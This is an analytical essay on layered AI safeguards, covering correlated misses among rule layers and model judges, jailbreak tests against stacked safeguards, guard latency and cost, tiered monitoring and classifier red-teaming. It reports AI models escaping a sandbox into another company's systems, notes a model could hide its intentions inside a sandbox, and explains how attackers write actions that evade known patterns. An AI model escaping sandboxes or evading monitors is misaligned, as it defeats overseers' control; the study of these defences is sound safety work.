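In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen and were then run on a million random inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

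Most of the trouble came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a triangle with one very wide angle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program gives the wrong answer.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, compared with 131 for majority votes among three programs. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios, and 68 per cent of them never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

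That conclusion is reasonable, but one very bad program heavily affects the averages. It failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that but bad at removing a mistake that many programs share, and the voting result looks almost exactly like the effect of one such mistake. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 31 per cent of trios would contain at least two of them and fail on all 419, giving an average of 131 failures per trio.

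Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, but it would have removed nearly all of them if the programs had failed independently. The expected 115 coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, come to about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, so the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on a broader set of tasks. They collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models and discarded any that failed three basic tests. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from one model, that share fell to 24 per cent. Changing the prompt given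 to the same model, for example by telling it to be unconventional, made hardly any difference.

No combination beat the best single model either. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, but one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. In the missile experiment, all the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so voting would not have helped someone who had picked Codex. Voting is most useful when you can't tell in advance which program is good.

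### Rule layers and judges on the same actions

A contest program has to compute an answer, whereas a guard only has to allow or block an action. Yang's study, which also found that the judge was sometimes another model, is much closer to the email assistant. It tested the judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns on the same 560 harmful actions.

The rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 actions, and Opus, one of the Claude judges, missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss 0.134 × 0.105, or 1.4 per cent. They jointly missed seven actions, or 1.3 per cent. Haiku, another Claude judge, also missed 10.5 per cent. If the two judges' misses were independent, they would jointly miss 1.1 per cent, but they jointly missed 29 actions, or 5.2 per cent. The formula gives a ρ of about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus, and 0.43 for the two judges.

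#### How many layers are two judges worth?

Yang turns the joint miss rate into a count of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. Suppose a system has n independent checkers and each misses a share g of harmful items. The share that gets past all of them is g multiplied by itself n times:

joint miss rate = gⁿ

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

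Real checkers have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean, which for two checkers is g = √(p₁p₂). With this choice g² equals p₁p₂, so two independent checkers always score exactly 2, however unequal they are. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

So the two judges together stop as much as 1.3 independent judges would. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and n is about 2.06.

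| Checkers | Harmful actions missed by all, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone, or Opus alone | 59 | 1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 1.47 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 |

Two checkers that miss exactly the same actions score 1, but the lowest possible score is higher when their miss rates differ. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86 per cent of harmful actions by itself. Paired with a judge, the list could not have scored below 1.83, so its actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are no evidence of independence. The lowest possible score is close to 1 for the pairs in the table.

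Yang reports no advantage from mixing judges from different companies where there are good records of which model answered. Only six actions got past both Haiku and a judge recorded as GPT-5.5, but the GPT judge had sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human for review, and Yang's main count treats a referral as a catch. If no human is available and a referral counts as a miss, the pair missed 31 actions and was worth 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges. On this stricter count, pairing a DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the harmful actions, with each of the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

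Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model, or use models trained on the same public text. This matters for companies that buy assurance from an outside supplier.

#### Accuracy is a poor guide to what a checker adds

Yang also added a fourth checker to groups of three judges and counted the actions it caught that all three had missed. On the stricter count, the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of these actions, depending on the group, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

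Yang then gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services. Its miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but it caught no additional action that three judges had missed. On the cloud collection, all four judges were already catching every action it newly caught. An engineer who compared only the rule layer's scores would have thought the system had become safer.

#### How far to trust the result

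The rule layer and Opus jointly missed only seven of 560 actions, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Yang also tried to show that rule layers and judges are independent, which takes more than failing to find a correlation. None of the four pairs fell reliably within the main limit that Yang had set in advance. Two judges with clearly related mistakes also passed a second, looser limit, so passing it is not evidence of independence.

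The number of test cases needed grows quickly as the target miss rate gets stricter. To be 95 per cent confident that two checkers jointly miss less than 0.1 per cent of harmful actions, an operator would need about 3,000 harmful test cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability aircraft software needs, no experiment can justify assuming independence.

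Independence alone isn't enough, either. The rule layer missed 52.9 per cent of harmful actions on the unfamiliar cloud collection. An independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses, so if the judge missed 10 per cent, about 5 per cent would still get past both.

The separation between rules and judges was also weaker on another team's material. Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from that team, and every checker missed more than half. The misses of rule-and-judge pairs were roughly midway between complete overlap and independence, while those of judge pairs were closer to complete overlap.

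Finally, the harmful actions in Yang's test were fixed in advance, and none was designed to get past these particular checkers. An attacker who knows the patterns can write actions that match none of them, and then only has to get past the judge. The 1.3 per cent figure therefore describes ordinary mistakes and labelled test cases much better than it describes an attack.

### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

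The overlap among Yang's judges fits a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

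Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and, where known, shared designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. If this trend continues, using two better judges could reduce each one's misses but leave them sharing a larger proportion of the misses that remain.

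Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen model, acting as judge, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. This matters even in a system with only one judge, because the judge may share the mistakes it has to catch in the main model.

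To test whether a checker is especially likely to miss the main model's mistakes, Ghanem proposes that an operator divide the checker's miss rate on those mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. A result of 1 means the checker is equally likely to miss mistakes from either source, and a result of 3 means it is three times as likely to miss a mistake if the main model made it.

Newer evidence is mixed on whether the trend continues. Nogueira and colleagues tested somewhat later models and found that the stronger ones had more distinctive failures in code. Weak models tended to make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. Of 254 solutions with one particular mistake of this kind, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models never made it. Yang's judges were newer still and their errors overlapped a lot, but Yang didn't test whether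 the overlap grows with ability.

The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues ask whether two models that are both wrong give the *same* wrong answer. A judge deciding whether to approve a payment can be wrong in only one way, so two judges that both err on the same payment always agree. The important question for guards is how often they err on the same item, and 60 per cent agreement on quiz answers can't be converted into a value of ρ. The quiz data may also overstate shared mistakes, because if the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the correct answer and appear to share a mistake. The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is plausible and worrying, but it has not yet been measured in current guard models.

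### Seven safeguards under attack

Unlike Yang's study, Alotaibi and Ahmed's includes an attacker. They protected a language model with seven safeguards: two filters on the prompt's text, a guard model, two probes, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a component that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. They then used automated attacks to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests.

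When the attacker adapts, "fail together" can mean three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, the less resistant of their two models.

| Measure | What the safeguards have in common | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request; the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard | No pair was clearly more alike than two attacks on the unprotected model |
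| Shared failure on one prompt | The exact prompt | Four of the seven hardly changed the model's answers |
| Failure of the assembled system | Nothing; the attacker targets the whole system | Without the guard model, 57 per cent of attempts succeeded, against 47 per cent predicted |

The formula for ρ applies to the second measure, because both checkers receive the same input. Researchers often estimate the first measure but describe it as the second.

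The first measure produced the null result. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards are in place, so failures can correlate even when safeguards share no weaknesses. To estimate this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards, and the runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the baseline average by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 by which the baseline varied between runs. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pairing added to the correlation.

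The second measure was hard to interpret for another reason. On 800 shared prompts, one text filter and one probe blocked nothing, so their misses matched perfectly, giving a correlation of 1. That correlation doesn't show whether the two checkers share blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such comparisons, so that idle safeguards are easy to recognise.

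The third measure matters most to an operator. The prediction for the assembled system was the number of requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. The real system did worse than predicted, and correlation can't explain why, because this count already allows for overlap. The prediction goes wrong because the safeguards affect each other. The standing instruction and the voting component change what the main model reads and writes, so a later safeguard receives different input in the assembled system than it did in its own test.

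The same thing happened with harmless requests, and the effect was larger. Counting every request that at least one safeguard refused on its own gave a predicted false refusal rate of 0.60. The assembled system's actual rate was 0.83. In 23 out of 100 cases, it refused a request that no safeguard had refused on its own. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398.

All this added very little safety. The guard model alone let 9 of 300 attacks through and refused 26 per cent of harmless requests. The full set of seven let 7 of 300 through, a difference too small to be meaningful, but refused 83 per cent of harmless requests. An operator would have been much better off with the guard model alone.

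Even the guard model's strength depended on the type of attack. The first type got past it in 3 per cent of attempts, while a second got past it in 19 per cent with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A miss rate or correlation measured on one type of attack may not hold for another.

The two protected models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model because safeguards that never fail leave no failures to correlate. On the more resistant Llama model, the attack on the unprotected version succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the baseline correlation varied between 0.17 and 0.50. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current products. The interactions between safeguards are a more general problem, since they can occur in any system that rewrites a prompt before checking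 it again.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots?

Two checkers can make correlated mistakes without having anything in common, because some items are hard for everyone. Ghanem sets this out using a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for separately written programs. Suppose four in five forged invoices are clumsy, and each judge misses 2.5 per cent of those. The fifth is skilful, and each judge misses 40 per cent of that kind. Overall each judge misses 10 per cent:

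0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%

Suppose also that the judges' mistakes are unrelated within each group. Both then miss

0.8 × (2.5%)² + 0.2 × (40%)² ≈ 3.3%

of forgeries, more than three times the 1 per cent that multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest. The general rule is that the joint miss rate equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, which is positive when the same items are hard for both.

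The other explanation is shared training. Two judges may have learned from the same text that a certain kind of request is normal, so both approve it even though a different sort of checker would easily catch it. A differently trained judge should help if shared training is the cause, but if the cause is difficulty, it will struggle with the same skilful forgeries.

Yang tried to separate difficulty from shared blind spots by using the other checkers' mistakes to score how hard each action was. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which checkers supplied the score and how Yang counted referrals to a human. Yang concludes that the true share can't be determined from the data. Two judges were less likely to miss disguised commands together, although these had looked like a promising example of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed found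 that difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation on one model and 34 per cent on the other.

The results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that difficulty alone doesn't explain why models make the same mistakes. On the same set of problems, all twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with more copies of themselves, so copies of one model probably share another source of error. For guards, this would make two copies of one judge the worst choice. Two different judges may be a little better, though Yang's results give little reason to expect much from changing the vendor.

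A checker that uses different evidence is more likely to catch what another checker misses. A skilfully forged invoice may get past any model that reads it, but it can't add the forger's account to the list of people the user has paid before, so a rule that checks the account number against that list works however convincing the invoice is. Probes may also help, since some evidence suggests that their mistakes overlap less with those of classifiers that read text. In principle, a deliberately different method can even do better than independence, with a negative ρ, if it is strongest where the other checker is weakest.

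A second checker can help even if its misses are correlated with the first one's, as long as it catches something the first one misses. Haiku missed 29 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, so adding it would stop the other 30 and cut the miss rate from 10.5 to 5.2 per cent. If their misses were independent, the rate would fall much further. Letting either judge block an action would also cause more false alarms. Opus raised 16 on the 379 harmless actions and Haiku raised 18, so together they would raise between 18 and 34. A third Claude judge, Sonnet, would catch only three of the 29 harmful actions that both missed.

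## What does each added model call cost in time and computing?

The third prediction is that every boundary takes time and computing, and how much it takes affects how many checks operators are willing to run. In Yang's test, a third Claude judge would have to review about 380 actions, all those the first two had approved, to catch three more harmful ones. Harmful actions are much rarer in live traffic, so each catch there would take far more reviews.

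### The price of splitting ordinary software

Many web applications consist of *microservices*, small programs that run separately and call each other over a network. Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues measured how much time and computing this takes in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023). They ran a demonstration web shop of eleven microservices in three forms, at 10,000 requests a second.

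| Form | Median response time | Processor cores in use |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven services with standard networking tools | 5.47 ms | 78 |
| Eleven services with a leaner message format and transport | 2.66 ms | 28 |
| All eleven parts merged into one program | 0.38 ms | 9 |

So about 93 per cent of the original response time and 88 per cent of the cores went to communication between services. Part of this is converting data into bytes to send and back again on receipt. Standard formats also label each field so that different versions of a program can read each other's data. The leaner form updates all its parts together, so it can omit the labels. Messages between services also have to cross the network, whereas parts of a single program can call each other directly in memory.

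Waiting for the slowest part adds further delay. *Application Defined Networks* (Zhu, 2026) describes cloud applications in which one user request sets off tens or hundreds of remote calls. If a request needs replies from 100 services and each is independently slow 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

Ghemawat and colleagues conclude that developers should write one program and let software assign its parts to machines. A blog review of their paper, also titled *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023), calls this controversial because ambitious attempts of this kind have often disappointed.

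The web shop is an extreme case because its parts do so little work. If a guard model takes 600 milliseconds to produce a verdict, 5 milliseconds of packing and sending data add less than 1 per cent. Most of the time and computing a guard adds goes into running a second model, so moving it to the same machine as the first would save very little.

### Teams of one to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much time and computing language models use when they split work. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty subtasks, each requiring one Python function. The sets covered a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing graphics. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

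Some subtasks formed a chain, in which each one needed the result of the one before. The length of the chain limits how much a team can gain, and *Amdahl's law* gives the limit:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speedup is a single worker's time divided by the team's time, p is the share of the work that can go on in parallel, and s is the number of workers. With p = 0.9 and five agents, a tenth of the work takes as long as before and the rest takes a fifth as long:

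1 / (0.1 + 0.9/5) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

| Task structure | Subtasks in the chain | Independent subtasks | p | Limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 times |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |

In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams sped up most on the highly parallel tasks and almost not at all on the highly serial ones, as the law predicts. The median speedup over all runs was 1.36. Even on the highly parallel tasks, teams generally fell short of the limit, although Claude's shortfall was not statistically significant.

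In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks, and the median speedup was 0.88, so a typical team took about 14 per cent longer than one agent. The true slowdown may be larger, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and left out any that still failed. All 91 retries were in this experiment.

The self-organised teams sent many more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but completed nothing. In one Gemini run, 45 per cent of the replies contributed nothing to the task, and some congratulated a teammate on finishing a function. But in these teams a fast agent could pick up work from a slow one. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds when a program assigned the work.

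Teams also used more *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write and suppliers usually charge for. On highly serial tasks with assigned work, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

The conflicts between agents matter more for safety than these figures for speed, tokens and idle rounds, which concern only efficiency. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. If one agent adds a spending limit to payment code and another replaces the file with an older version, the limit disappears without any component reporting a fault.

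The median number of test failures was 19 in self-organised teams and 4 in teams with assigned work. These failures occurred during the work, when the agents could still fix them, and the agents themselves reported when a subtask was complete. The counts therefore show that conflicts caused more errors along the way, but they don't measure how many remained in the finished code.

### How long a guard takes

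Unlike an added agent that can share the work, a guard model takes over none of it, so at best it adds no delay.

A guard's delay depends heavily on how much it writes, because a language model can read its whole input at once but writes its output one token at a time. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes one token, allow or block, while the one in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens per check. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes several model checks in sequence, and *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also sends feedback to the main model, which may have to plan the step again. At the fast end, *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) times a check that matches text patterns without a model.

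| Type of check | Added time | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | about 0.0002 s | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Small classifier | 0.04 s | *AgentRedBench* |
| Language model, one-token verdict | 0.02 to 0.03 s | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Language model, longer written verdict | 0.6 s | *StepGuard* |
| Several model checks in sequence | 2.9 to 7.5 s | *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* |
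| Model check, with replanning if needed | 5.1 s on average, 24 s at most | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* |

The measurements used different hardware and tasks, so small gaps in the table mean little. The one-token figure also excludes network time and applies only to inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which a long email thread could exceed. But the slowest check takes about 30,000 times as long as the fastest, and hardware differences can't plausibly explain most of that gap.

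Hardware still affects how long the checks take. Running them in sequence took 7.5 seconds with a model on the research team's own machine, but 2.9 seconds, including network delay, with a different model that Google hosts.

The number of checks matters as much as how long each one takes. StepGuard's guard ran 4.22 times per task, which added 2.53 seconds, or about 7 per cent of the total task time. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a judge to review critical operations by a programming agent. The judge made 7.8 decisions per task on average, which raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38 per cent. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls on the same tasks and raised the time by 356 per cent and the cost by 364 per cent. That is about 3.4 seconds per call for AgentSentinel and 6.2 for AgentBouncer, but AgentSentinel made about eight times as many calls.

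### Checking before, during and after the work

Suppose the email assistant's input filter and its final check each take 0.6 seconds. The main model starts writing after 0.4 seconds and finishes after 4 seconds. The final check covers either a text answer to a question such as "When is the plumber coming?" or the proposed $240 payment.

| Arrangement | User sees first words | Text answer complete | Payment can start |
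|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.4 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Filter, main model, final check in sequence | 5.2 s | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Filter in parallel with main model, then final check | 4.6 s | 4.6 s | 4.6 s |
| Filter in parallel, text checked as it streams | 0.6 s | 4.0 s | 4.6 s |

The parallel filter adds no delay here because it finishes before the main model does. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured the same effect in an unusual system that runs models on encrypted text. Its guard models ran alongside a main model writing a 200-token answer and all finished first, so they added no delay. But one of the guards, Llama Guard, took up about 140 gigabytes of memory on a second graphics processor. When that guard and the main model shared the same encrypted data instead, the system could handle only eight requests at once, down from sixteen. The third prediction is therefore too strong about time,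 since some checks add no delay, but it holds up well for computing.

Streaming, which means checking an answer as it is written, saves the reader the most time. A year ago, most openly available guard models judged an answer only after the main model had finished it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced a version that labels each token as it appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains that writing out a full label after every token would take a lot of computing, so its guard calculates a score from its internal state instead and gives a verdict at every point in one pass through the text. *PGuard* (2026) uses the main model's internal state, which it reads during the pass that produces the next token. This saves most of the second model's work by giving up a separate model, much as Ghemawat and colleagues saved work by merging the web shop.

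A streaming guard has to check an answer before it is complete. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes false alarms on sensitive but harmless text, and misses under attack. For example, if the assistant is summarising a bank's fraud warning, the opening sentence may describe exactly how the fraud works. The guard must either stop the answer there or let it continue, and it can't take back words the user has already read.

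Streaming doesn't speed up the payment, because the judge can't start until the main model has produced a payee and an amount, and the payment tool can't start until the judge has returned a result. In Amdahl's terms, this check is entirely serial. A faster judge would shorten the 0.6 seconds, but running the judge in parallel with the payment would mean paying before the check was finished.

While it waits, the assistant can do other work, such as drafting the reply to the plumber, as long as it doesn't send the reply until the payment has gone through. It could also submit several unrelated payments to the judge for review at the same time, but the rule layer would first have to reserve the money for each one to keep the total under the monthly cap.

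### How expense leads to fewer checks

The best-documented case of people dropping a check because it slowed them down involves Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By default, Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. According to Trębacz and colleagues, these requests frustrated users, and some switched to a mode with no restrictions while others wrote exceptions that were far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which let Codex run almost any program.

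The slow checker in this case was a person. When OpenAI gave the checking to a judge model, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. An added model call can therefore make a system faster overall if it replaces something slower. It may also improve safety if users leave the check on as a result.

OpenAI also limits what the judge reviews. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review, and the judge reviewed the other 720. If each review took 0.6 seconds, those 720 would take about seven minutes, and all 10,000 would take 100 minutes. The restriction seems sensible because the sandbox limits the harm, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review.

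The judge runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted. OpenAI doesn't give cost or speed as the reason for this choice, so it is only a possible example of weakening a check to save money or time. AgentBouncer explicitly proposes savings, including a faster model for its judge and longer lists of resources that the system allows or blocks without calling the judge. The paper warns that longer lists could fit the attacks in the test set too closely and work less well on others.

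#### Cheap checks that decide what the expensive ones see

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. In some launches, this reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computing. OpenAI says the time and computing such models need make them hard to run on all content, so in areas such as biology and self-harm it uses small, fast classifiers to select what the reasoning model reviews. Claude Code's auto mode is tiered similarly, and PGuard can pass flagged content to a slower guard.

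The savings can be very large. Suppose a first check takes 0.02 seconds, flags 2 per cent of items, and passes those to a judge that takes 6 seconds. The average time per item is

0.02 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.14 seconds

instead of 6. But the judge can no longer catch anything that the first check misses. In effect, both checkers must agree before the system blocks an item, which raises the miss rate from 10 to 19 per cent in the earlier example of two independent checkers.

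The remedy is to make the first check very sensitive and accept more false alarms, which the judge can clear. OpenAI's small classifiers follow this principle. If the first check misses 1 per cent of harmful items, the two checks together miss about 10.9 per cent. If the extra sensitivity makes the first check flag 10 per cent of items instead of 2, the average time rises to 0.62 seconds, still about a tenth of the judge's time.

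OpenAI has since extended tiered monitoring to much more of its own research. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the wider monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models use to run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't charge customers for this and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. The 16 and 20 per cent figures are percentages of different things, so they don't show that monitoring now takes more computing.

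The earlier monitoring focused on the work that OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI does not attribute this gap to cost. Monitoring of its internal coding agents was already nearly complete in March 2026, when IT Brief Australia reported that it missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, mainly because of unusual or local set-ups.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a new system that starts with probes that run on every token the monitored model produces. Three further layers follow, which are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A probe needs little enough computing to run all the time, so the layers that need more can run on only a small share of the activity.

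#### Sampling and checking later

An operator can also save money by checking a random sample. PGuard has an option to score the text only once every few tokens, on the grounds that harmful content usually runs over whole phrases or passages. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover repeated misbehaviour but a poor way to stop a single bad action. If the judge reviews one payment in ten, a single forged invoice has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding review, while an agent that misbehaves twenty times has only a 12 per cent chance of avoiding it every time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

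Checking afterwards has a similar weakness. OpenAI sometimes runs its policy-reasoning model in the background, so that users don't have to wait but the company can still step in. In its research monitoring, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the pause system, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour. That may be fast enough to interrupt a training run lasting weeks, but not to stop the email assistant's payment, which would have gone through in the first few seconds.

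## How much should a checker see?

The fourth prediction is that every boundary hides information, so a checker may miss harm it would have caught with more context. Results from two of Anthropic's production systems seem to conflict on this point. The guard on its chat models let fewer attacks through after Anthropic gave it more of the conversation to read. In Claude Code, Anthropic hides much of the conversation from the judge, and the judge got worse when Anthropic tried restoring the hidden text.

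### Judging an answer together with its question

The guard on the chat models is meant to stop *jailbreaks*, which are requests phrased to get answers that a model's safeguards should block. The main worry is detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. Language models turned the list into training examples, and Anthropic trained two guard models on them. The input classifier read the user's prompt, and the output classifier read the answer as the main model wrote it and could stop it at any token.

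With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent without them. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic and used 23.7 per cent more computing power.

The output classifier did not receive the prompt, and the input classifier made its decision before the answer was generated. An answer like "yes, but use twice as much of the second one" could be about a cake or something dangerous, and it is impossible to tell which without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues knew about this gap, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code or make the answer unintelligible to anyone without the prompt. But the classifier still had to predict, from the prompt alone, what an answer might conceal.

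*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks by paid *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got through because the harm was apparent only to someone reading the prompt and the answer together. Disguising a conversation can also make the answers less useful to the attacker. Under two attacks of a related type, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

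To fix this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guard models with a single one, an *exchange classifier*. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time with the prompt still in its context. It needed no special training, because they used their standard input classifier and gave it the answer as well as the prompt.

An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers (1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.9 per 100,000). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier used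 about 50 per cent more computing than the separate ones.

Fifteen vulnerabilities are a small sample. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the fifteen about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is probably a bigger problem for the comparison. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so it was more capable and also had more context.

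The refusal rates somewhat strengthen the case for context. On real traffic, refusals fell from 0.073 per cent with Cunningham's version of the separate classifiers to 0.038 per cent with the exchange classifier. A classifier that had only become stricter would have refused more. The figures cover the first week after each system's launch, so the traffic may have differed, but you would expect a checker with better evidence to produce both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, as the exchange classifier did.

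### Making the fuller check affordable

To recover the extra computing, Cunningham and colleagues first built a *cascade*, a tiered check like OpenAI's, in which a cheap classifier decides what an expensive one reviews. Their first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

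0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

The cascade used 5.4 times less total computing than the exchange classifier, partly because it had a newer large classifier with more efficient software, which would have cut computing by a factor of three on its own. Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find attacks that worked across all the questions.

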